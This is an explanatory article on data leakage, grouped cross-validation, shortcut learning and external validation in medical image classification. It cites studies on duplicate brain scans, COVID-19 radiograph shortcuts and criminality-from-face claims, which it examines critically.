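Public datasets can contain the same image several times, especially when they are built from older collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked the most widely used public collections of brain-tumour scans in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. In the Nickparvar collection, 460 of the 1,600 official test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the official training set. In the SARTAJ collection, 88 of the 394 test files (22.3%) were exact copies of training files. About 83% of SARTAJ was also in Nickparvar, so a model trained on Nickparvar and tested on SARTAJ is tested mostly on images it was trained on.

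The two collections have no patient identifiers, but some of their images come from the 3,064 slices that Li and Oluwadare used, which do. Vangala and colleagues matched the images and recovered identifiers for 201 of the Nickparvar test images. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from a patient with another slice in the training set. The other 1,399 test images cannot be checked this way.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks and tested them with and without the 460 duplicated images, and found that balanced accuracy was on average 0.9 points higher without the duplicates. They suggest that the duplicated images may have been harder to classify than the rest, or that 12 epochs with strong augmentation were too few for the networks to memorise individual images.

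This result does not mean the collection is sound, because the remaining test images could still share patients with the training set, and probably many did. Li and Oluwadare's audit found no exact duplicates among its 3,064 slices, yet splitting the slices at random still raised the score by 3 to 5 points. Searching for duplicates is worthwhile, but it cannot replace keeping each patient's images together.

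The choice of method for finding duplicates also matters. A common technique reduces each image to a short code, called a perceptual hash, and flags pairs with similar codes. Vangala and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays that had no duplicates between training and test sets, and it flagged 93% of the test images because all chest X-rays look broadly alike. They instead shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and computed the correlation between the pixel values of every pair. With a threshold of 0.98, this flagged none of the X-rays.

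### Copies made before the split

Augmenting images before splitting them can also put related images in different folds. Suppose a developer has 200 images, each from a different patient, makes nine rotated, flipped or cropped copies of each, and then randomly splits all 2,000 into ten folds. Each test image will have about eight other versions in the training set. The network should recognise the test image easily, because augmentation is meant to teach it to ignore rotation and cropping. A margin of error calculated from all 2,000 predictions will also look about three times smaller than it is, since there are only 200 patients. Yagis and colleagues list augmentation before splitting among the known forms of leakage but did not measure its effect.

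Oversampling can cause the same problem in one class. Given 180 healthy and 20 diseased images, some developers copy each diseased image until the classes are equal in size. If they do so before splitting, nearly every diseased test image has exact copies in the training set, while the healthy ones have none. The network can then appear to detect close to 100% of diseased images, which is particularly misleading because detecting the rare class is usually the network's purpose. Developers can avoid both errors by splitting the data first and then augmenting or oversampling only the training folds.

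Cutting long recordings or large images into pieces has a similar effect. *Resting-State EEG Signal for Major Depressive Disorder Detection* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a depression study that recorded the brain activity of 64 people and cut the recordings into one-minute segments. The study used 10-fold cross-validation on 510 segments, so different segments from one person were very likely in both the training and the test folds. Tiles cut from one microscope slide carry the same risk.

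Calculations made on the whole dataset before splitting it are often less harmful if they do not use the labels. When Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected for differences between scanning sites using all participants at once, the correlation between predicted and true values changed by at most 0.01. Adjusting for other participant characteristics in the same way lowered the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09, so this kind of leak can make a model look worse. Selecting features using all the labels was again far more damaging, and raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48.

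For a convolutional network, the usual calculation of this kind is the average brightness used to normalise the images. An average over 200 images will hardly differ from one over 180, so the effect on accuracy is probably negligible. But computing the average from only the training folds takes no extra work, and readers then don't have to judge whether the difference mattered.

### Images the network saw during pretraining

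Test images may also have been used in pretraining. This can happen when a developer downloads a network pretrained on a large public collection, then fine-tunes and cross-validates it on 500 images from the same collection. Rearranging the folds doesn't help, because all ten networks start from the same weights. The risk is small for a network pretrained on everyday photographs and tested on a hospital's own scans. It is larger for networks pretrained on medical images, because the field has few large public collections and researchers often reuse them.

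Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined this overlap in data for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Most of the public training and test sets for such models draw on one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Between 83% and 100% of the patients in four test sets also appeared in one widely used training set. The study covered vision-language models rather than simple classifiers. It did not examine the data used to pretrain the image encoder (the part that turns a slide into numbers), because such data are typically not public. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained medical network may likewise be unable to check its pretraining data for overlap.

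They did find that encoders represent slides from the same patient very similarly. For an encoder called TITAN, the average similarity between two slides, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 for the same patient, 0.74 for different patients at the same institution, and 0.23 for different institutions. A small classifier on top of such an encoder could therefore recognise a patient even without fine-tuning the encoder, which is consistent with the gap that Albzour found with fixed weights.

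Overlap between the pretraining data and the test images probably inflates the score more if pretraining used the same labels, because the weights may already encode the correct answers for those images. If pretraining used the images without diagnoses, the effect is likely to be smaller, since the network may just represent them unusually well. The safest course is to choose weights whose documentation lists the training data and to remove any overlapping images or patients from the evaluation. If the training data is not listed, testing on images taken after the weights were released is a good alternative.

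### Testing the evaluation with random labels

A developer can check an evaluation for leakage by repeating it with shuffled labels. If there are two equally common classes, the score should fall to about 50%. A much higher score means information about the test labels is reaching the training process.

Whether the test can reveal related images in different folds depends on how the developer shuffles the labels. Suppose 200 photographs from 25 patients are split into random folds, and the network recognises every patient. If the developer shuffles the labels image by image, the other seven photographs of a test patient have a mixture of both labels. Recognising the patient then doesn't help the network predict the test photograph's label, so it scores about 50% and the faulty evaluation passes the test.

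The developer should instead give each patient one random label and apply it to all eight photographs. The network can then match a test photograph to the same patient's photographs in the training set, which have the same label, so the score rises towards 100%. Yagis and colleagues shuffled labels by person in this way, which is why their slice-level folds scored about 95%. For copies made by augmentation, the developer should shuffle the labels of the originals before making the copies. If a patient's images have different labels, as with two eyes, the developer can swap whole sets of labels between patients with the same number of images.

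One shuffle can be misleading when there are few patients. If the network gets either all or none of a patient's photographs right, the score for 25 patients has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so it could fall anywhere from 30% to 70% even without a leak. The average over ten shuffles should fall between about 44% and 56%. A leak as large as the one in the brain scans would still show up in a single shuffle.

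The network also has to train for long enough to fit the random labels. When Yagis and colleagues kept each person's slices in the same fold, their networks reached only 63 to 84% accuracy on the randomly labelled training slices, compared with 99 to 100% when they assigned slices to folds at random. Tuning on leaky inner folds probably favoured settings that memorise well. If training accuracy stays low in a random-label test, a score near 50% is only weak evidence that the folds don't leak.

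Even a well-run label-shuffling test misses some problems. It can't detect whether pretraining included the test images with their true labels, because knowing those labels doesn't help predict shuffled ones. It also can't detect a confounder, such as the camera used, because shuffling breaks the link between the confounder and the labels.

### Building grouped folds

Grouped cross-validation keeps all images of one patient, object or recording in the same fold. The choice of group depends on the cases the network will be used on. Jahan and colleagues point out that a random split gives a valid estimate of performance on objects already in the training data. That might suit a factory that inspects the same 25 machines every day, but a hospital that expects new patients needs to group by patient.

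With ten folds, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give every image a group number. All slices, tiles and visits of one patient share a number, as do photographs of both eyes.
2. Search for duplicates, and merge any two groups that contain the same image.
3. Take one class at a time, and list its patients from the most images to the fewest.
4. Deal the first ten patients one to each fold. Put each further patient in the fold that has the fewest images of that class so far.
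5. Check that no group number occurs in two folds and that every fold contains every class.
6. In each round, augment, oversample and compute normalisation values using only the nine training folds.
7. If the round needs inner folds or a separate set for early stopping, divide the training patients by group for those too.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the five-fold method of Jahan and colleagues. Some of their classes had only five objects, of very different sizes, so a standard procedure for grouped and class-balanced folds could not put every class in every fold, and they wrote their own. If some patients have images of several classes, it helps to place those patients first, each in the fold where the class totals stay most even.

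Step 7 is easy to forget. If images from the same patient fall in different inner folds, the search will favour settings that help the network recognise individual patients, and these settings may work poorly on new patients. The outer score will still be unbiased, but the network will be worse than it could have been.

Grouped folds usually differ in size, so the average of the ten fold scores no longer equals the score over all pooled predictions. Jahan and colleagues' best network scored 98.0% by the first measure and 98.8% by the second. The developer should decide in advance which one to report. If the network will make one decision per patient, the developer also needs a patient-level score, which can be calculated by averaging the predictions for each patient's images and counting the patients classified correctly.

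The fold scores will also vary more than they did with random folds, because each fold contains few independent cases. In the waste experiment, every network did worst on the fifth fold, which held three of the five hardest objects. All 11 pretrained networks misclassified one potato peel. This variation is useful to know about, and random folds would have hidden it.

### Too few patients or no patient identifiers

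A class with six patients can't appear in all ten folds. The simplest solution is to use fewer folds, such as five, and repeat the procedure with different allocations of patients. Small studies sometimes split by image because they have few participants. Wu and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they call it nearly impossible to run 10-fold cross-validation on participants in such studies. The 64 people in the depression study they describe would give ten folds of six or seven, with about three from each group. The fold scores would be very noisy, but each fold would test the network on people it wasn't trained on.

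With even fewer patients, a developer can leave out one patient at a time. This leaves the most data for training, but computing AUROC again requires pooling scores from different networks. The method also doesn't prevent tuning on the test data, which Wu and colleagues say happened in their earlier studies.

No arrangement of folds can make up for having only six or eight patients, and more photographs of the same people add little.

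Missing identifiers can sometimes be recovered. The original release of a dataset may include patient numbers that later copies lack, as Vangala and colleagues found. File names, dates and scanner records can also show which images belong together.

If no such records exist, the developer can group images by appearance. Jahan and colleagues used a program to form initial groups by comparing photographs taken in sequence, based on features from a pretrained network and the colours along the image borders. They then looked through thumbnails and merged groups that showed the same object on another background or in a different arrangement. They accept that a few photographs of one object may still be in separate groups. If files are numbered in the order of collection, a cruder method is to cut the list into ten consecutive blocks, which keeps most related images together but may leave the classes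 unbalanced.

If two identifiers might belong to the same patient, it is better to merge them, because keeping them separate can put related images in both the training and test sets. Merging two different patients by mistake only makes the folds slightly less even. Some of Li and Oluwadare's 233 identifiers differed only in their final letters and might have belonged to the same person. When they excluded all 734 slices in the doubtful groups that spanned more than one fold, the gap for ResNet50 rose from 4.3 to 5.0 points, although the exclusion also changed the mix of tumours.

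If the developer cannot reconstruct the groups at all, the cross-validated accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy to expect for new patients. Jahan and colleagues recommend reading any result from a random split of images this way.

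## Can cross-validation reveal that a network relies on the wrong cue?

Grouped folds keep a network from recognising individual patients, but it can still recognise the equipment that took the images. Suppose a developer has 100 images of diseased tissue from one microscope and 100 of healthy tissue from another, each from a different patient, and the second microscope produces slightly bluer images. A network that learns only that blue means healthy will classify all 200 images correctly, because colour matches the label in every training set and test fold. The microscope is a confounder, a property that is unrelated to the question but coincides with the labels. Shortcut learning is a network's reliance on such a cue, which may be easier to learn than the signs of disease.

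The link between microscope and diagnosis does not have to be perfect. If 90% of the diseased images come from the first microscope and 90% of the healthy ones from the second, a network that recognises only the microscope scores about 90%. Its fold scores vary just as they would for a network that scores 90% by detecting the disease. In a hospital with one microscope, the network that recognises only the microscope would give every patient the same answer.

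More folds or repeated splits don't help, because they rearrange the same images. Nested cross-validation keeps the test images out of the tuning, but the inner folds contain the same link, so tuning may favour settings that exploit it. More images from the same two microscopes only narrow the error bar around a misleading estimate. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* that cross-validation misses differences in how hospitals acquire images because these differences are spread equally over the training and test folds.

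### Two studies of criminals' faces

A much-discussed example is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, which they defended in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017). They trained a convolutional network to tell criminals from non-criminals using ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled criminals. To remove irrelevant differences, they cut out the faces, aligned them, converted them to grey and evened out the brightness. The network's accuracy was 89.51% in 10-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, compared with 61% for always answering "non-criminal".

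The problem here is that the label coincided completely with the photograph's source. Wu and Zhang used a program to gather the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the web, mostly from the sites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. Chinese police had published 330 of the other photographs as those of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the remaining 400. Sampling error matters little here, since the binomial margin for all 1,856 photographs is only 1.4 percentage points.

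In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported an even higher accuracy of 97% for a convolutional network, also in 10-fold cross-validation, on 10,000 photographs. The standard deviation across folds was only 0.91 percentage points. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that all 5,000 "criminal" images were mugshots from one American government database, while the 5,000 "non-criminal" images came from five other face collections.

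| Property | "Criminals" | "Non-criminals" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the photograph | A printed picture | A live person |
| Camera | One model | Various |
| Original colours | Grey | Colour, later converted to grey |
| File format | PNG, which keeps all detail | JPG, which discards some |

Any row of this table could be enough to separate the classes without any information about crime. A mugshot also shows only that the police arrested someone, not that the person committed a crime.

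Hashemi and Hall mentioned the different sources, but thought that they "might have slightly contributed" to the result. They also retrained the network on men only, because men appeared in 96% of the mugshots but only 75% of the other photographs. The accuracy hardly changed, so sex is an unlikely explanation, but this test did not remove any of the differences in the table.

They later retracted the paper for another reason. In the notice, *Retraction to: J Big Data (2020) 7:2*, they explain that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval before using people's biometric data. The notice does not mention the sources of the photographs.

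### Why random labels do not settle the matter

Some critics of Wu and Zhang suspected overfitting because the sample was small. Wu and Zhang replied that when they randomly labeled the same faces, average accuracy fell to 48%. They reported similar results when they randomly labeled only the criminal faces or only the non-criminal faces. They argued that if overfitting explained the original accuracy, the classifiers should also have separated the randomly labeled groups.

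They were right that ordinary overfitting does not explain the 89.51%, but the reason is that cross-validation tests the network only on faces left out of training. With random labels, even a network that had memorised its training faces would score about 50% on the left-out ones.

The random-label result is evidence against some kinds of leakage, but not against a confounder. A network that had learned only to tell police photographs from web photographs would show the same fall, from about 90% to about 50%, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between label and source.

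Wu and Zhang also argued that they needed a smaller sample because their photographs varied so little. All showed men of the same ethnicity in the same pose, with the facial features aligned. This is reasonable for learning, since the network does not have to cope with different poses. But uniform faces may also make it easier for the network to pick up a small systematic difference between two sources of photographs.

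### Smiles, cameras and social status

The case study *Criminal machine learning*, on the course website Calling Bullshit, also suggests that overfitting was not the issue and examines the photographs instead. People usually choose pictures for a company website to make a good impression, which is not the purpose of an official ID photograph. Wu and Zhang found that the criminals' upper lips were on average 23.4% more curved, and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller. Smiling straightens the upper lip and widens that angle, so the network may have been detecting faint smiles.

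Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for expressions such as smiling, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, not as smiling. This makes little difference to the evaluation, because a relaxed expression can also depend on the occasion of the photograph. Wu and Zhang accepted that they had not controlled for such subtle differences.

They had taken more care over technical differences. They removed traces of compression and added random noise to the photographs to mask any faint pattern left by a particular camera. They also trained classifiers on the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which they considered independent of the camera.

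| Classifier | No added noise | Weaker noise | Visible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| Support vector machine, all features | 89.0% | 81.0% | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine, landmarks only | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.3% |

Even with visible noise, the convolutional network stayed well above 61%, so a faint camera pattern probably does not explain the whole result. The loss of almost 13 points could mean that the noise hid either such a pattern or real facial detail. Landmark positions do not solve the problem either, because they move with the expression.

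Wu and Zhang conceded that they had no data to control for social status, and they speculated that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. They also called treating court convictions as the truth "a serious oversight". Calling Bullshit had suggested that the network might be learning which faces make a conviction more likely, since studies of jury trials have found that unattractive defendants are convicted more often. Cross-validation cannot detect this problem because it scores every prediction against those same conviction labels.

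### One classifier and three face collections

Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the effect of mixed sources with a much simpler classifier. They took 1,721 mugshots from the database that Hashemi and Hall had used and 1,721 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public face collection. They described each picture by the directions of the edges in small patches and trained a support vector machine on 60% of the pictures. It separated "criminals" from "non-criminals" with 95.86% accuracy on the other 40%.

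They then applied the same classifier to 689 photographs from a third collection, FERET, in which they expected few or no convicted criminals. It classified 63% of the photographs as criminal, probably because these posed portraits look more like mugshots than the everyday photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild do.

The 95.86% may be slightly too high. The mugshot database contains only 1,573 people, so some must have appeared more than once, and the random split could have put the same person in both the training and test sets. This possible overlap does not affect the FERET result. The experiment cannot prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the same cues, but it shows that a network can reach about 96% accuracy without any information about crime.

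It takes little effort to test a classifier on a few hundred people from another source, nearly all of whom should be negative. Wu and Zhang's closest test used four photographs each of ten male students. They report that the classifications were consistent more than 83% of the time, but not how many of the students their network labelled as criminals.

### COVID-19 on chest radiographs

The same design was common in medical imaging early in the pandemic, when many papers reported that networks could detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive radiographs from publications and other online sources and 112,120 negative radiographs from a single American hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 and kept each patient's images on the same side of the split.

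The networks did well on left-out radiographs from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues used a held-out test set instead of cross-validation, but 10-fold cross-validation on the same sources would also have missed this drop. Simpler models showed a similar drop. The drop was also similar when the test counted radiographs as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the Spanish cases were just harder to recognise.

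To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues computed which parts of each radiograph most influenced the network's answer. These often included the letters marking the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the letters between one positive and one negative radiograph. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold in the negative image and fell about 280-fold in the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This is direct evidence that the network used the letters, although it comes from a single pair of images.

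When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data, performance again fell sharply on the other dataset, even though both Spanish classes came from one region. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts work at new hospitals. At other hospitals, their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network can do well on the new radiographs without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of the networks' performance to real signs of COVID-19.

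### Matching the sources

The simplest check is to count how many images of each class came from each hospital, camera, file format and period. If every source contributed only one class, no analysis of the labelled images can fully separate the effect of the source from that of the disease. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper on predicting labels from images if its data have this flaw.

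If each source contains images of both classes, the developer can match the classes by keeping equal numbers of each from every source. This can discard most of the data. In the example where 90% of each class came from its own microscope, the second microscope produced only ten diseased images and the first only ten healthy ones, so exact matching leaves 40 of the 200 images. Collecting both classes in the same way from the start is much better.

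Even a few images that break the usual link between a cue and a class can help show whether a network relies on that cue. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, traced the origins of 7,216 brain scans in a public collection with three tumour classes and a no-tumour class. One older dataset, Br35H, supplied 1,229 of the 1,416 no-tumour images in the training folder, but few of the tumour images. The test set had 391 no-tumour images and 96 tumour images from Br35H.

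Asare's published scores are enough to calculate how one convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-M, did on each group of images. It correctly classified all 391 no-tumour images from Br35H but only 58 of the 96 tumours (60%) from that source. It correctly classified 304 of the 305 tumours from another source, which had no healthy images. A network that partly associates the look of Br35H with healthy brains would produce this pattern. However, the network called at most 23 of the 38 misclassified Br35H tumours healthy, and the tumours from Br35H may be harder to classify or wrongly labelled. The high score on the other source may also reflect patient overlap, since 296 of its 305 images came from patients who also had images in the training folder.

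Matching the classes can only account for properties that someone has recorded. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one specific difference between the classes, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could use such differences to separate the positive and negative radiographs in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset. They detected no such shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but those datasets could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

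### Testing on the background alone

Another check is to hide the part of the image that matters and see whether a network can still predict the label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth*, using 93,203 Spanish chest radiographs and five-fold cross-validation. They blacked out a rectangle around the lungs, then trained and tested networks on what was left. The AUROC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Predictions from age, sex and the direction of the X-rays alone reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found 2 of 35 cases of disease.

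This shows that the background contains usable cues, but it doesn't show that a network trained on whole images relies on them. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested their networks trained on whole images on masked ones. For every condition, these networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, which is more worrying. But masked images look unlike anything in the networks' training data, so the exact scores are hard to interpret. The edges of the image can also contain real signs of disease, such as fluid that extends beyond the mask.

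The result should also be compared with the right chance level. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut squares of 20 × 20 pixels from images in 13 cancer datasets and compared the networks' accuracy on them with 50%. On one set of skin images, four networks all scored 93.42% on the squares from each of the four corners. The identical scores suggest that the networks gave every image the same answer, which would be right 93.42% of the time if the larger class made up that share of the images. Balanced accuracy or AUROC would have avoided the problem. On tissue slides, even a corner contains stained tissue, so a corner square does not test the background alone.

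A network can pass this check and still use a shortcut inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues also studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Without the disc, their networks scored close to chance, as they should. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two classes, a network trained on the disc alone reached an AUROC of 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, and disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma.

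### Shuffling pixels and editing cues

Ong Ly and colleagues destroy the content of the whole image instead of hiding part of it. They shuffle the pixels of each image at random, which removes all anatomy but keeps the overall distribution of brightness, and then train and test a network on the shuffled images. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that brightness alone predicts the label. They estimate the AUROC at another hospital as

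internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

| Training data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 radiographs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest radiographs (CheXpert) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

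Across all the datasets, the internal AUROC was on average 0.20 too high, while the estimate was 0.04 too low. Individual estimates can be much further off, as the electrocardiograms show, and for CheXpert the internal score was closer to the truth than the estimate was. The method is therefore more useful for warning that an internal score may be inflated than for correcting it. It also misses any cue that depends on shape, such as the letters on the radiographs, and it counts brightness as a shortcut even where disease makes the lungs look whiter.

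A developer who suspects a particular cue can get stronger evidence by changing only that cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a network may encode which scanner or hospital an image came from without using this information for its diagnosis. Swapping the letters on two radiographs, or imaging the same tissue with two scanners, tests whether the diagnosis changes. This works only for cues that someone has thought of and can alter without affecting the signs of disease.

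## When is an externally collected test set needed, and how large should it be?

Images from another hospital can expose a cue that nobody thought of, if the cue works differently there. Collecting such images takes time and money, and whether a study needs them depends on its claims.

A paired comparison on the same folds can support the narrowest claim, that one method beats another on a particular dataset, as long as any tuning is nested. The claim that a network works on new cases from the same source also requires grouped folds, or a held-out test set if the claim is about one trained model. The claim that it works on images from other sources requires testing it on such images.

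The network that performs best in cross-validation may not perform best on data from another source. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained nine deep networks to detect abnormal heart sounds in recordings of 753 children. The best network in five-fold cross-validation grouped by patient had an AUROC of 0.903, but its AUROC was 0.806 on 1,000 recordings from another public collection. Another network had an AUROC of 0.862 in cross-validation and 0.985 on the same 1,000 recordings.

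### What changes between training and testing

The tests below are ordered by how much can differ between the training and test images.

| Test | What changes | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation or random holdout | Only the individual cases | Use on similar cases from the same source |
| Later cases from the same site | Time, and whatever changed with it | Continued use at that site |
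| One site left out at a time | Hospital, equipment and patients | Use at sites like those in the study |
| Separately collected set | Possibly also how people chose and labelled the cases | Use at the site or sites tested |

To test on later cases, the developer trains on images from before a cut-off date and tests on images from after it. The test set should exclude later images of patients in the training set. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) took a network developed on radiographs of 9,860 patients and tested it on a more recent set of 5,893. A hospital can usually do the same with little extra work, because it keeps producing images. But if its equipment, staff and patients have hardly changed, the test is not much harder than a random holdout.

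With data from several hospitals, each hospital can be its own fold. The developer uses all but one hospital for training and any tuning or early stopping, then tests the model on the one left out. The tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* mentions "internal-external" validation as a newer option for such data.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how well cross-validation predicts performance at a new site. They had 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn as the new site and used the other four to estimate the AUROC there in two ways, by ordinary four-fold cross-validation with the four sources mixed together and by leaving out one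 of the four at a time. The table shows the average error of each estimate, where a positive number means the estimate was too high.

| Model | Sources mixed | One source left out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Transformer | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.07 | 0.00 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for all four models. Leaving out a source removed most of this bias, but single estimates could still be far off. For ResNet, their errors had a standard deviation of 0.14. With only five test sources, even the average errors are uncertain by several hundredths. Still, for every model, the root-mean-square error of the estimates was smaller with a source left out than with ordinary cross-validation.

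Small image collections often can't support this design because every hospital needs to contribute cases of every class. With only two hospitals, it also gives just two results, each from a network trained at a single site.

A separately collected set is the hardest test because other people may have chosen the patients, taken the images and assigned the labels. Not every set from a second site is that independent. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) used 5,300 dental X-rays from two clinics in Bangladesh. Both clinics had the same X-ray unit and sensor, and their images were labelled under the same protocol. The macro-F1 was 0.979 in grouped cross-validation on both clinics together, and 0.974 and 0.968 when the network was trained on one clinic's images and tested on the other's. Rahman and Bagci point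 out that this tests the network on new patients but not on new equipment.

### How far performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms published between 2015 and early 2021. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies explained which algorithms' performance fell the most.

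According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, the external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets, and only about 5% of the algorithms improved by 0.05 or more. Small test sets produce large differences by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many large gains as large drops. Many internal scores were probably also too high because of tuning or leakage, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. But researchers may be less likely to publish an algorithm that fails its external test.

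A newer review found smaller drops, but it covered very few studies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) included six CT or MRI studies published since 2022. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03 across the four studies that reported one. A network for detecting neck fractures did worse. In a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) stayed at about 85%, but its specificity (the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%.

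Results in other fields vary just as widely. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan study whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and a handwriting study whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages not used in training. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye-tumour study whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the two groups of patients differed in how often their tumours turned malignant.

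The internal score needs as much scrutiny as the external one. In *Overall Staging Prediction for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC)*, Cheung, Kwong and colleagues (2025) trained a small non-convolutional neural network on measurements taken from CT scans. Its accuracy was 88.8% during model building, which used 10-fold cross-validation on 279 patients. Accuracy was 76.7% on 120 other patients from the same collection and 74.5% on 310 patients from a hospital in Hong Kong.

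Accuracy therefore fell by 12 of the total 14 points before the network was tested on data from a new source. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Cheung and colleagues had adjusted the number of layers and other settings to improve the result, so selection bias probably contributed. They also describe the 88.8% as a result of model training, so it may include cases on which the network had trained. The remaining difference of 2 points has a margin of error of about 9, so the study can't show whether accuracy changed in Hong Kong. A reader who saw only the first and last figures would probably attribute the drop to the new hospital.

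Ren, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based prediction of organ involvement in Sjogren's syndrome*, used biopsy images to identify which patients with this autoimmune disease had damage to major organs. They developed their system on 124 patients from one hospital and tested it on 97 from another. AUROC fell from 0.836 on the internal test set to 0.732 on the external one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. A standard approximation gives the external AUROC a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.83. The internal score is probably even less certain, because it came from only part of the 124 patients. Ren and colleagues also chose the final system, a combination of three networks, because it scored best on the internal test set. The true drop in AUROC could therefore be considerably smaller than 0.10, or larger.

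### Harder cases or a worse network

A lower score at a second hospital may mean that the network has learned something specific to the first, or that the second hospital's cases are harder. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report enough results in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* to roughly separate these two explanations. They trained convolutional networks on chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both, then tested them on other patients from those two institutions and on radiographs from Indiana. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia.

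| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at its own hospital and 0.717 at NIH, a drop of 0.085. But the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so the NIH cases or their labels were harder to predict for both networks, and training elsewhere accounted for only about 0.03 of the drop. The NIH network fell by only 0.055 when tested at Mount Sinai, but it scored 0.107 below Mount Sinai's own network on the same radiographs. These comparisons are approximate because NIH supplied more training images, but they show that the drop between hospitals can overstate or understate the effect of training elsewhere.

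The network trained on radiographs from both Mount Sinai and NIH had the largest drop, from 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana. Its Indiana score was still the best of the three networks. The 0.931 was misleadingly high because 34% of Mount Sinai's radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with only 1% of NIH's, and ranking the radiographs by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Developers should therefore compare networks by their external scores, not by how much each score dropped.

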